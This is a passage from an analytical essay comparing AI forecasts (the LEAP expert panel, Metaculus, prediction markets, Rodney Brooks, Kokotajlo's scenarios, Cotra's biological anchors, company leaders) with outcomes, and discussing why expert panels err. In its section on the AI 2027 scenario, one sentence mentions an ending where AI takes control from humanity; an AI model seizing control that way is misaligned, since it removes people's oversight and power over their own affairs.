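The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute publishes medians and spreads of the forecasts from the panel (LEAP) rather than an agreed text. Several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 had failed before the year was over.

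| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33% by about the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
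| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

The outcomes for FrontierMath, revenue and work tasks come from Todd, a panel member whose own FrontierMath forecast of 32% was higher than most. LEAP members made their FrontierMath forecasts in the summer of 2025. Half a year earlier, the AI Digest respondents had expected 40% on a benchmark of the same name by the end of 2025. The LEAP panel was carefully chosen, had more recent evidence and could count an extra year of progress, yet it expected a lower score than the newsletter's readers did. The two groups may have had different rules for settling the question, but scores on FrontierMath rose to 94%, so a small difference would hardly matter.

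The programming forecast proved wrong even sooner. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a top score of 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached that score since the survey closed. (Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025.) The 33% represents only five of 15 problems, and a reader of the institute's post pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones. AI as a whole had therefore improved less than the jump in the top score suggests, though the experts had still expected the change to take five years.

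The experts' median forecast of task length fitted the slower of the two trends that the United Nations panel cited, whether or not they calculated it that way. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a person would need for the software tasks that a model can complete. At an 80% success rate, the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which matches the experts' median. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 6.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model while the survey was still open.

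These early results exaggerate how one-sided the errors are, because forecasts for the end of 2026 that underestimated progress can already be proved wrong, while overestimates can't be until January. LEAP's members were also right about some things. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none.

Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, both experts and superforecasters in LEAP raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, and the superforecasters moved about twice as far. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. In 2022, superforecasters had been the more sceptical group. The experts' median date for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely.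 Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% than to 50%.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where thousands of volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy. It isn't strictly a market, because users don't trade. The site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and a second forecast that favors people with good records. It has by far the longest public record of numerical forecasts about AI, and two reviews of that record appeared in 2023.

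Metaculus studied all 64 yes-or-no questions about AI that had resolved on its site. The ordinary median had a Brier score of 0.207 and the weighted forecast scored 0.182. Both beat the baseline of 0.25, but the median across all subjects on the site scored about 0.13. The crowd therefore knew something about AI, but not much. In Metaculus's simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. The poor score may therefore come from hard questions rather than bad calibration, although 64 questions are too few to be sure.

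Metaculus found better results on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. It treated each one as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer would be below 10 or below 20, and averaged the Brier scores. The median scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the range.

The second review covers a tournament that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Across these questions, the forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, because the crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. A panel's errors about capability and deployment can cancel out in the same way. Some of the errors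 on computing power came from a temporary surge in the price of graphics chips, which AI forecasters could not be expected to foresee.

Prieto scored forecasts by comparing the probability each gave to the true answer with the probability from an evenly spread guess. On average, the crowd's probability was about 1.6 times as high, compared with about 4.5 times for all numerical questions on Metaculus. A Metaculus employee objected that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for the site. That is a fair point, but within the tournament the crowd did no worse on questions about two years ahead than on those less than a year ahead.

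Prieto also mentions a July 2021 analysis that found weak evidence of the opposite bias, in that the Metaculus crowd seemed to have expected slightly more AI progress than had occurred. Anyone who checked this record while the second AI100 panel was writing would have had some reason to forecast slower progress, just before AI became much more capable.

In January 2020 the site opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which now has more than 1,600 forecasters. The median forecast was 2028 in October 2022 and later moved to January 2026, which The Decoder described as about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. By July 2025 the median had moved later again, to May 2027, with a quarter of the probability after May 2030. A 25-year shift within a few years is much larger than any in Grace's surveys. It suggests that the original date was far too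 late or that forecasters came to think the definition was easy to meet, but the median alone doesn't show which.

### Why markets are weak over five years

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. Anyone who spots a mistake in the price can profit by correcting it. This incentive is weaker for five-year questions, because traders have to leave their money in the contract until the question resolves.

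Suppose a contract pays a dollar in five years if AI does not win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, while 82 cents in a savings account paying 4% a year would grow to a dollar in the same time. Even a trader who is certain that AI will fail has no reason to pay more than 82 cents for the contract. At that price, the opposite contract costs 18 cents, so the market can show an 18% chance of something that every trader considers impossible. The 2022 tournament's forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% for Olympiad gold differ by a factor of almost four, but the price in such a market could not show which one traders believed. An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on open contracts.

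Question wording is as serious a problem as money. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI requires one system to pass several tests, including a conversation test modelled on the discontinued Loebner Prize. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament instead predicted whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. This gives a clear answer, but it means they were partly predicting Bostrom's opinion. LEAP's panellists forecast what share of their own panel will agree that a description fits. The institute presented one of these results, 23% for a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, as if it were the probability of that scenario. Critics pointed out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* that the figure was the share of panellists the average expert expected to choose the scenario, and the institute corrected the wording.

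Questions about benchmarks are more precise, but they may still have to be annulled. In 2026 Metaculus asked what the highest scores on several AI benchmarks would be before September, and it had to annul the part about the hardest tier of FrontierMath. If a question can fail within a year, a five-year question about a named test runs a considerable risk of failing too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complained that Metaculus and the markets cover only a small sample of topics of general interest and that disputes over how to resolve questions often spoil the results.

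Few people trade on distant or technical questions. Only seven people traded on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a play-money market on whether Metaculus defines general AI too loosely, so its price of 76% is in effect a very small opinion poll. *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* had 248 traders. By June 2026 they gave a 99% chance that an AI would score at least 80% on the main part of FrontierMath by the end of the year. They were right, but by then they were mostly following recent results. A market that does this well helps people keep up with AI, but it doesn't show that its traders could have predicted those results five years earlier.

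Secret test results are another problem for AI forecasting, because a few people at a laboratory may know an answer months in advance. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament commented on Steinhardt's second review that they had skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score. Economists often welcome traders with inside information because they make prices more accurate. But employees owe their companies secrecy, and outsiders may reasonably avoid a market where they could be betting against someone who has seen the answer.

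### Comparison with the 2021 panel

Nobody can show that any of these groups beat the 2021 AI100 panel on a shared question, because the panel gave no probabilities and forecast no test scores. The closest match is Steinhardt's contest, which opened a month before the panel's report and also dealt with language models at the level of GPT-3. The paid Hypermind forecasters expected MMLU to rise by 13 points in a year and MATH to pass 50% by 2025. These forecasts were much too low, but a reader would still have learned from them that steady and substantial progress was likely. They were more useful on this topic than the panel's report, which suggested that the dominance of deep learning might be ending.

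The panel did better on robustness. It listed brittleness among the limits of deep learning, while the Hypermind forecasters expected more progress in recognizing deliberately altered pictures than researchers achieved. A fair grader might give each side one point, though a test of altered pictures covers only a small part of what the panel meant by brittleness.

The panel and the tournament also addressed nearly the same question about the Mathematical Olympiad. The panel listed a gold medal among the field's open challenges, and a year later the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of a gold-level result by July 2025. The superforecasters look worse only because they gave a number. The panel's members might have said 1% or 30% if asked, and they set no deadline for the challenge.

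Comparisons with the other groups would be unfair to the panel. The AI Digest respondents and LEAP's members made their forecasts after ChatGPT's release, and most of them after o3's. The Metaculus question on general AI was open while the panel was writing, but its "weakly general" system only has to pass a short list of tests, a much lower bar than the human abilities the panel had in mind. Today's best-known real-money exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, opened in 2020 and 2021, and neither had yet built up enough trading on five-year AI questions for a useful comparison.

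## Individual forecasters

Individual forecasters don't have to agree on wording with anyone. Several put dates on their claims in the years when the AI100 panels mostly avoided dates, so their errors are easier to find. The two most comparable to the panels are a roboticist who sat on the 2016 panel and a researcher who published a month before the 2021 report.

### Rodney Brooks

On 1 January 2018, sixteen months after the first AI100 report, Rodney Brooks posted a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, and some say "by" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalled that many readers had probably thought him very pessimistic, but he now thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall. The table scores seven of the predictions with the labels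 used for the panels.

| Prediction from January 2018 | When | Score at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | Not before 2028 | Open, but very likely to be borne out |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of one major US city | Not before 2032 | Too slow |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Borne out |
| A city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | 2027 to 2031 | Open |
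| A robot in a laboratory demonstration takes a package from a vehicle into a house | Not before 2025 | Borne out |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Disputed |
| People can use a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't repeat itself | 2025 | Disputed |

Brooks did much better than the panel on self-driving cars. The panel wrote that autonomous transportation would soon be commonplace, while he expected "a very slow start and roll out". In the summer of 2026, Brooks declared the 50-city prediction correct a year and a half early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He thought Waymo would end 2026 in ten cities and would then have to grow fivefold in a year to prove him wrong. Waymo was already in 15 cities by the end of October, so it would have to grow a little more than threefold, which is still unlikely.

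He was too pessimistic about how soon a single city would have a driverless taxi service. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had ruled out before 2032. He did not count this as an error, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck and companies had originally promised cars that needed no such help. That criticism of the companies is fair, but he agreed to count taxis with remote help for his 50-city prediction, and by that rule his 2032 prediction was wrong.

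The form of Brooks's predictions also helps him. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something happens too soon, so it is safest for things that nobody is trying to build. Brooks (2022) raised this problem himself in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*. Nobody was working on special freeway lanes for driverless cars or garages where cars park themselves, and he asked whether he deserved any credit for predicting that they wouldn't arrive soon.

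His record on language models is weaker. On whether he saw them coming, he answers "No and yes." The "yes" refers to his prediction that something new would take over AI between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers had already published the key paper. He counts this as correct because ChatGPT became the main topic in AI in 2023 and the transformer paper dates from 2017. But he had predicted something "beyond deep learning", and language models are deep neural networks. In January 2022 he complained that all the candidates so far were derived from deep learning, and said he would probably have to give himself a bad grade if nothing else came. He also wrote that there was "nothing as astounding or important as people imagine" in large language models. A year later he still thought the next big thing might be neurosymbolic AI, which was also the 2021 panel's favourite.

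Brooks considers his prediction about conversational agents too optimistic because language models have no lasting memory of their own. A more generous grader would count it as correct, because ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations since 2025.

The 2016 panel's best-informed member on cars gave his dates in 2018. He may have become more cautious after the panel finished, so the panel did not necessarily ignore him.

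### Kokotajlo's scenario and the 2021 panel

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, described the next five years of AI in *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote the most plausible 2022 he could, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. The piece was for a workshop on such scenarios. He gave no probabilities and expected reality to diverge quickly from the story. The table compares his scenario with what the second AI100 panel wrote on the same subjects a month later, almost always without dates.

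| Year | Kokotajlo | 2021 panel | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large language models into chatbots that people pay for | Chat programs have great potential | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a paid version three months later |
| 2023 | Training a top model costs hundreds of millions of dollars; driverless cars are not coming soon | Training runs can't keep growing at the pace of the 2010s; driverless cars arrive gradually | Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $191 million to train; Waymo carried passengers without drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco |
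| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips; AI propaganda is everywhere | Talk of an AI "race" hides other choices; propagandists use AI to deceive | US chip controls began in 2022; AI fakes had no clear effect on the European elections that researchers studied |
| 2025 | Developers make models work longer on an answer instead of making them bigger | Explicitly designed systems may be starting to return | Reasoning models brought most of the year's gains |
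| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work; world economic growth does not speed up | AI takes over many mundane tasks; large economic disruption takes many years | Agents finish long software tasks; no large effect on employment |

The panel and Kokotajlo differed most on how language models would improve. The panel knew about GPT-3 and scaling but suspected that deep learning was reaching its limits. Kokotajlo started from the same evidence and asked what developers would obviously try next. He explains the steps in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). Developers would train a program that predicts text to hold a conversation, then let it write notes to itself while working out an answer, and then have several programs share a task and check one another's work. He called such groups "bureaucracies", and developers now call them agent frameworks. He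 says he was lucky to get the years so nearly right.

The panel did as well as Kokotajlo or better on some other subjects. It expected driverless cars to spread gradually, which they did, while Kokotajlo predicted that they would be stalled in 2023 because the technology couldn't handle the real world at an affordable price. Both expected little effect on the economy as a whole.

Kokotajlo's most serious error was about propaganda. He expected political campaigns and governments to use AI so heavily that by 2026 the internet would split into territories, each with its own censorship, and Mormons would build a "Christian Coalition" version with its own email and payment systems. He told Collier that he was "probably just wrong about this overall", though he thinks the real effect is hard to measure. The 2021 panel's safer prediction, that people would use AI to deceive, was right.

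Kokotajlo also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but most of the factories were late and the shortage got worse. He thought interest in chatbots would fade that year because most potential users would already have one. He also predicted that AI would learn to act independently by playing games, and that the breakthrough of 2025 would be expert-level play at the negotiation game Diplomacy. Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy at a high level in 2022, although its opponents didn't know it was a machine. Developers instead built the agents of 2025 by training models on programming, mathematics and web research. Kokotajlo says he should have done some simple arithmetic about video games, because processing the images costs a lot and would bring in little revenue.

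In *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), an outside grader scored 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 from a scenario by Kokotajlo. By the grader's yearly counts, 19 were fully right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The fully correct share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on those for the year before. Technical predictions were more accurate than social ones, and the grader thought Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated AI's abilities. This is only a rough check, because the grading took about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and included several scores that the grader changed after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

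### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Alexander's *Biological Anchors* explains, Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain performs, then how much it would take to train a neural network that performs the same amount. She adjusted for better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed, and worked out when somebody could afford the training run.

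In a simplified version, G is how many times more computation the project needs than the largest run so far, c is the yearly growth in available computation, and a is the yearly improvement in algorithms. The number of years to wait is then

ln G / (ln c + ln a).

Suppose G is a trillion and available computation doubles every year. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, the wait is about 29 years, so an estimate made in 2020 gives 2049. If they improve by 200% a year, the wait is about 15 years and the date is 2035.

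Cotra gave 2050 as her median date, and her estimate probably went wrong on the rate of algorithmic progress. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), she was close on the price of computing and on how much companies would spend, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. The 30% figure came mainly from a study of how efficiently programs could learn one image-recognition task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that task, whereas language models still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra had flagged the rate of algorithmic progress as the part of the estimate she was least sure about.

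Alexander's claim that her forecast is twenty years too late is a comparison with his own forecast, since transformative AI has not yet arrived. But one of her inputs is already known to have been badly off, and correcting it moves her date much earlier.

In August 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion and less to events. The researchers in Grace's surveys had barely moved their main date by then. Readers of Cotra's update would have known that a well-informed person took the possibility of transformative AI by 2030 seriously. The 2021 panel's summary contained no such warning.

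### AI 2027

Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, and in April 2025 he and several co-authors published a second scenario, *AI 2027*. In it, AI takes over programming at the leading company in early 2027, speeds up AI research, and becomes far more capable than people within the year. In one ending, AI takes control from humanity.

The AI Futures Project checks its *AI 2027* scenario by estimating how fast events are moving compared with it. At a pace of 65%, for example, a development that the scenario places a year away takes about 18 months. In February 2026 the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the pace at roughly 65% for measurable predictions and found most of the others on schedule. In August the project raised the figure to between 70% and 90%, but it had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so the two figures are based on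 different sets of predictions.

The scenario was clearly wrong on some points. It has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the authors found no sign of this. They had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was two months at most. They also overestimated how much the public would be talking about AI. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

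None of this tests the scenario's most important claims, which are about what happens after AI automates programming. Its authors count programming as automated when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. They now expect this to happen later than it does in the scenario. Their estimates moved later during 2025, but in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

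In one of the project's newer methods, the date depends heavily on how much AI now speeds up programmers, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to about 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore has to double about 4.2 times, from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. But the evidence he cites for the present speed-up ranges from 1.04 times, in a study by METR, to four times, in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The same calculation gives the spring of 2029 if the true figure is 1.2, and September 2027 if it is four.

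### Company leaders and Todd's review

In 2017 Brooks collected predictions by car and technology executives about when self-driving cars would arrive. By January 2026, 18 of the 20 predictions on his current list had passed their dates, and by his count none of the 20 had come true. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in April 2019 that a million autonomous Tesla taxis would be on the road by the end of 2020. There were none then or a year later. Brooks also cites a history of such promises that begins with General Motors, which told visitors to the 1939 World's Fair to expect autonomous cars by 1960.

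The leaders of AI companies have done much better lately, according to Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts. Todd ranks superforecasters and the general public last because they underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

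That rule would not have helped with cars. An executive who in 2017 promised something for 2020 was looking three years ahead. Tripling that gives 2026, and Brooks still found nothing delivered as that year began. Executives in both industries had money and reputations at stake, so self-interest doesn't explain why one group was so much more accurate. A more likely reason is that a car company has to satisfy regulators and handle every odd situation on the road, while an AI company can release a model that is only usually right. Todd's ranking also covers a single period of unusually fast progress, which favours whoever was most optimistic.

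Todd is open about his errors. In March 2025 he published an article arguing for a significant chance of general AI by 2030, and critics accused him of repeating company hype. He now considers about three of the figures he gave for the end of 2026 on track and three or four too slow. As a member of LEAP, the expert panel described earlier, he expected AI to score 23% on a hard programming test by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% a year early. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones by December 2027. If the solution that OpenAI announced in September 2026 holds up, his Brier score on that question is 0.86. Only his forecast that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

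He gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread early benchmark scores by expecting them to rise in equal steps, when low scores tend to multiply. After a rise from 2% to 4%, 8% is a better guess for the next score than 6%, followed by 16% and 32%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts improved.

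Todd also names an unusual success. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the coming progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### Investors who grade themselves every year

The investor Nathan Benaich and his team make about ten predictions for the next twelve months in each annual State of AI Report. The State of AI Report (2026) lists the results of all 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The latest round was the weakest for full hits, with two out of ten.

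Benaich's team tries to pick events that are unlikely in any given year, so its lower score doesn't mean it forecasts worse than the 2021 AI100 panel, which got 11 of 15 claims right.

The list is more useful for showing where short-term forecasts fail. On predictions made up to 2024, the team scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but only 38% on investment, even though its members are professional investors. Many of the predictions it missed came true later. In 2018, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of the dispute, so the same prediction could have been right in a five-year report.

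The team grades its own predictions and invests in the AI industry, so the ones it marks as partly correct deserve a little suspicion. But it publishes a reason for every grade and keeps its wrong predictions on the list.

### Who gets remembered

Many people forecast the future of AI, and the public mostly remembers those who turned out to be right. With so many forecasters, some will have impressive records by luck alone. If 1,000 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right.

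The possibility of luck matters most for Kokotajlo, whose scenario is famous largely because it was accurate. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, who worked on the second scenario, wrote of the first that "He got it all right", then listed several errors. But coin-tossing is a poor model of Kokotajlo's success, because few people in 2021 wrote a detailed story for each of the next five years, which left few lucky winners to choose from. He also invited critics to produce a more accurate scenario from that year. Grading every story from the workshop he wrote for would be a better test than grading only his. One of the scenario's imitations, *What 2025 looks like* (2023), covers less than three years because its writer felt unable to imagine five, and it has attracted far less attention.

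Choosing forecasters in hindsight is a smaller problem for Brooks and Cotra. Brooks was already an obvious person to compare with the 2016 panel in January 2018, since he had been a member and had just published a list of dated predictions. Cotra's report was influential before anyone could check its forecasts. Both underestimated how fast language models would improve. Kokotajlo did best on that subject, but he is also the one people had the most reason to pick afterwards, so the case for trusting individuals over panels is weaker than his success suggests.

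Collier, who describes herself as a moderate by instinct, told Kokotajlo that bold futurists seemed to have a better record on AI than sensible moderates. He agreed and cited Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who predicted in the 2000s that general AI would arrive in the late 2020s. Legg's date has not come yet. Kokotajlo also mentioned people who had been too bold, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who had expected general AI by now. A fair count would include every bold forecaster of the 2000s, most of whom are much harder to identify.

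A forecaster's next prediction is a better test of skill than the one that made them famous, because the famous one was picked out in hindsight. Kokotajlo was already well known when *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, so grading it avoids this problem. Its predicted pace of progress has so far been close but somewhat too fast, and its boldest claims are still unresolved. A fuller test would start by choosing forecasters now, perhaps everyone who published AI forecasts in 2026 with specific dates attached, and a random sample of AI researchers. They would all give probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers would report every score in 2031, including those of people who had since stopped forecasting.

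## Why panels expect too much or too little

The AI100 panels expected too much of self-driving cars and too little of language models and mathematics. Neither caution nor belief in hype can explain both errors on its own. At least seven causes are plausible. Some affect only committees and others affect anyone who forecasts AI, so comparing the panels with the surveys and tournaments is one way to test them.

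### Agreed wording

Suppose a panel of 12, the size of the 2026 AI100 panel, discusses whether AI will progress fast over the next five years. Three members give fast progress a 60% chance and nine give it 10%, so the mean is 22.5% and the median is 10%. A sentence the whole panel can agree on will probably call fast progress "unlikely" and may leave out the minority's view. The mean is a better forecast than the median by the Brier score if the true chance is above about 16%, so readers are worse off without the minority's view only if the three know something the nine don't.

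Panel members may well know something that discussion often fails to bring out. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the facts in that candidate's favour were scattered among the members, fewer than a quarter did, because people mostly talked about what they all already knew.

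Scientists who write climate assessments describe something similar. For *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues interviewed scientists who had written assessments on ozone and ice sheets. Jonathan Shanklin, co-discoverer of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses about future climate had often been "actually worse than those in the report" by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought both had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities.

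If agreed wording is the main cause, a panel's text should be less dramatic than the average of its members' private forecasts. Nobody has published such forecasts for an AI100 panel, so this is untested. Some evidence suggests that discussion can improve estimates. In *Aggregated Knowledge From a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people at a live event general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Averaging the agreed answers of just four groups of five gave a more accurate result than averaging all the individual answers. But those groups agreed on numbers, which AI100 panels rarely do.

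The loss of minority views also doesn't explain the 2021 panel's clearest mistake, which was to argue at some length that the dominance of deep learning might be ending. It can explain why a report omits something, but not why the majority was wrong.

### Fear of false alarms

Scientists can expect ridicule if they predict a dramatic event that never comes, but when they fail to predict one that does, many of their colleagues have usually missed it too. Brysse and her co-authors argue that scientists therefore tend towards "erring on the side of least drama". They attribute this partly to outside pressure but mainly to the profession's own values, such as restraint and scepticism, which lead scientists to demand more evidence for surprising conclusions than for dull ones. They found the same habit where no political interests were involved. Some geologists, for example, resisted the idea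 that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too spectacular.

The main evidence comes from checks of old IPCC projections. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose 3.3 mm a year. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release. Leaving them out could only make the projected warming too low.

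The IPCC knew when it published its 2007 report that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than its models had predicted. The report still assumed that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant, and projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. It could have given the model results with a warning, combined several rough estimates, or called its figure a lower bound. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. Several scientists who worked on the report later said that this was the best judgement possible at the time, which may be true, but it was also the least alarming option.

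Brysse and colleagues also describe how scientists can be criticized for raising an alarm. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said that it would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which critics had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

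Other climate scientists doubt the theory. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called the evidence for it "weak tea". He attributed the IPCC's mistakes to a preference for quantities that scientists could calculate, and pointed out that plenty of researchers readily make dramatic predictions. In a comment on the post, a scientist signing as "stefan" replied that such researchers are exceptions, that staying in the moderate mainstream is much safer, and that consensus writing probably pulls a text toward the lowest common denominator.

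The temperature record supports the doubters. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather, Schmidt and colleagues checked 17 model projections from 1970 to 2007. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for actual greenhouse gas emissions. If there is a bias, it seems to affect the processes that scientists understand least, such as the collapse of ice sheets. Brysse and her colleagues concede that they had few cases and that other explanations are possible.

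AI researchers have at least as much reason to fear false alarms, since their field has a long history of broken promises. But the 2016 panel predicted without hesitation that a city would be full of self-driving cars, which is also a dramatic prospect. The risk to a scientist's reputation may depend on what everyone else is saying, and in 2016 nobody risked ridicule by believing in self-driving cars. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory much harder to refute.

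### The charge and the choice of members

According to AI100, the standing committee prepared for the 2021 report by funding two workshops, partly in response to feedback on the first report. It chose them from more than 100 proposals. One was about software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other was about AI in care work. Each workshop led to one of the panel's 14 questions. The committee settled the charge, "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life", almost a year before GPT-3 appeared.

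The panel delivered what the committee had asked for. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021), the panel's chair, Michael Littman, said public conversation had shifted from excitement to concern about fair and ethical use. Steven Sloman, another member, said the main takeaway was AI's "mixed reception" in society. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils* also emphasised everyday applications and their abuse.

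If the charge is what matters, a panel should do well on the subjects in it and overlook others. The 2021 report fits this reasonably well, since it was strong on bias and deception but omitted AI-assisted hacking, which a commission with a defence brief had covered six months earlier. A committee that responds to criticism of the last report will also tend to correct the faults readers have already noticed. In 2019 readers could see that the first panel had concentrated on North America and had few social scientists, but hardly anyone could yet see that it had underestimated language models.

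However, the charge can't explain wrong answers to questions the committee did ask, such as those about more general AI and building in human knowledge.

The choice of members may explain more, since none of the 17 worked mainly on large language models. Specialists did better than superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament, so knowledge of a subject seems to help. But the specialists still expected too little progress, as did the machine-learning researchers in Katja Grace's surveys. A few more language-model experts would probably have improved the 2021 report, but it would probably still have underestimated progress.

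### Time spent drafting

The 2021 report appeared about two years after the committee set its charge and almost a year after the panel started work. A panel on that schedule has to forecast about six years ahead to cover the five years after publication. Climate assessments have the same difficulty. New methods for estimating ice loss came after the deadline for the IPCC's 2007 report, although its authors had seen some of the results.

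Panels can expect too little partly because they start from old figures. The AI Digest survey about 2025 gave respondents a combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. As Epoch AI later noted, OpenAI's share of that figure dated from August 2024, and by December OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, which implies growth of 3.4 times. The same growth from the newer figure gives about $22 billion, and actual revenue was $30.4 billion. By this rough calculation, the old baseline accounts for about 40% of the error, and expecting too little growth accounts for the rest.

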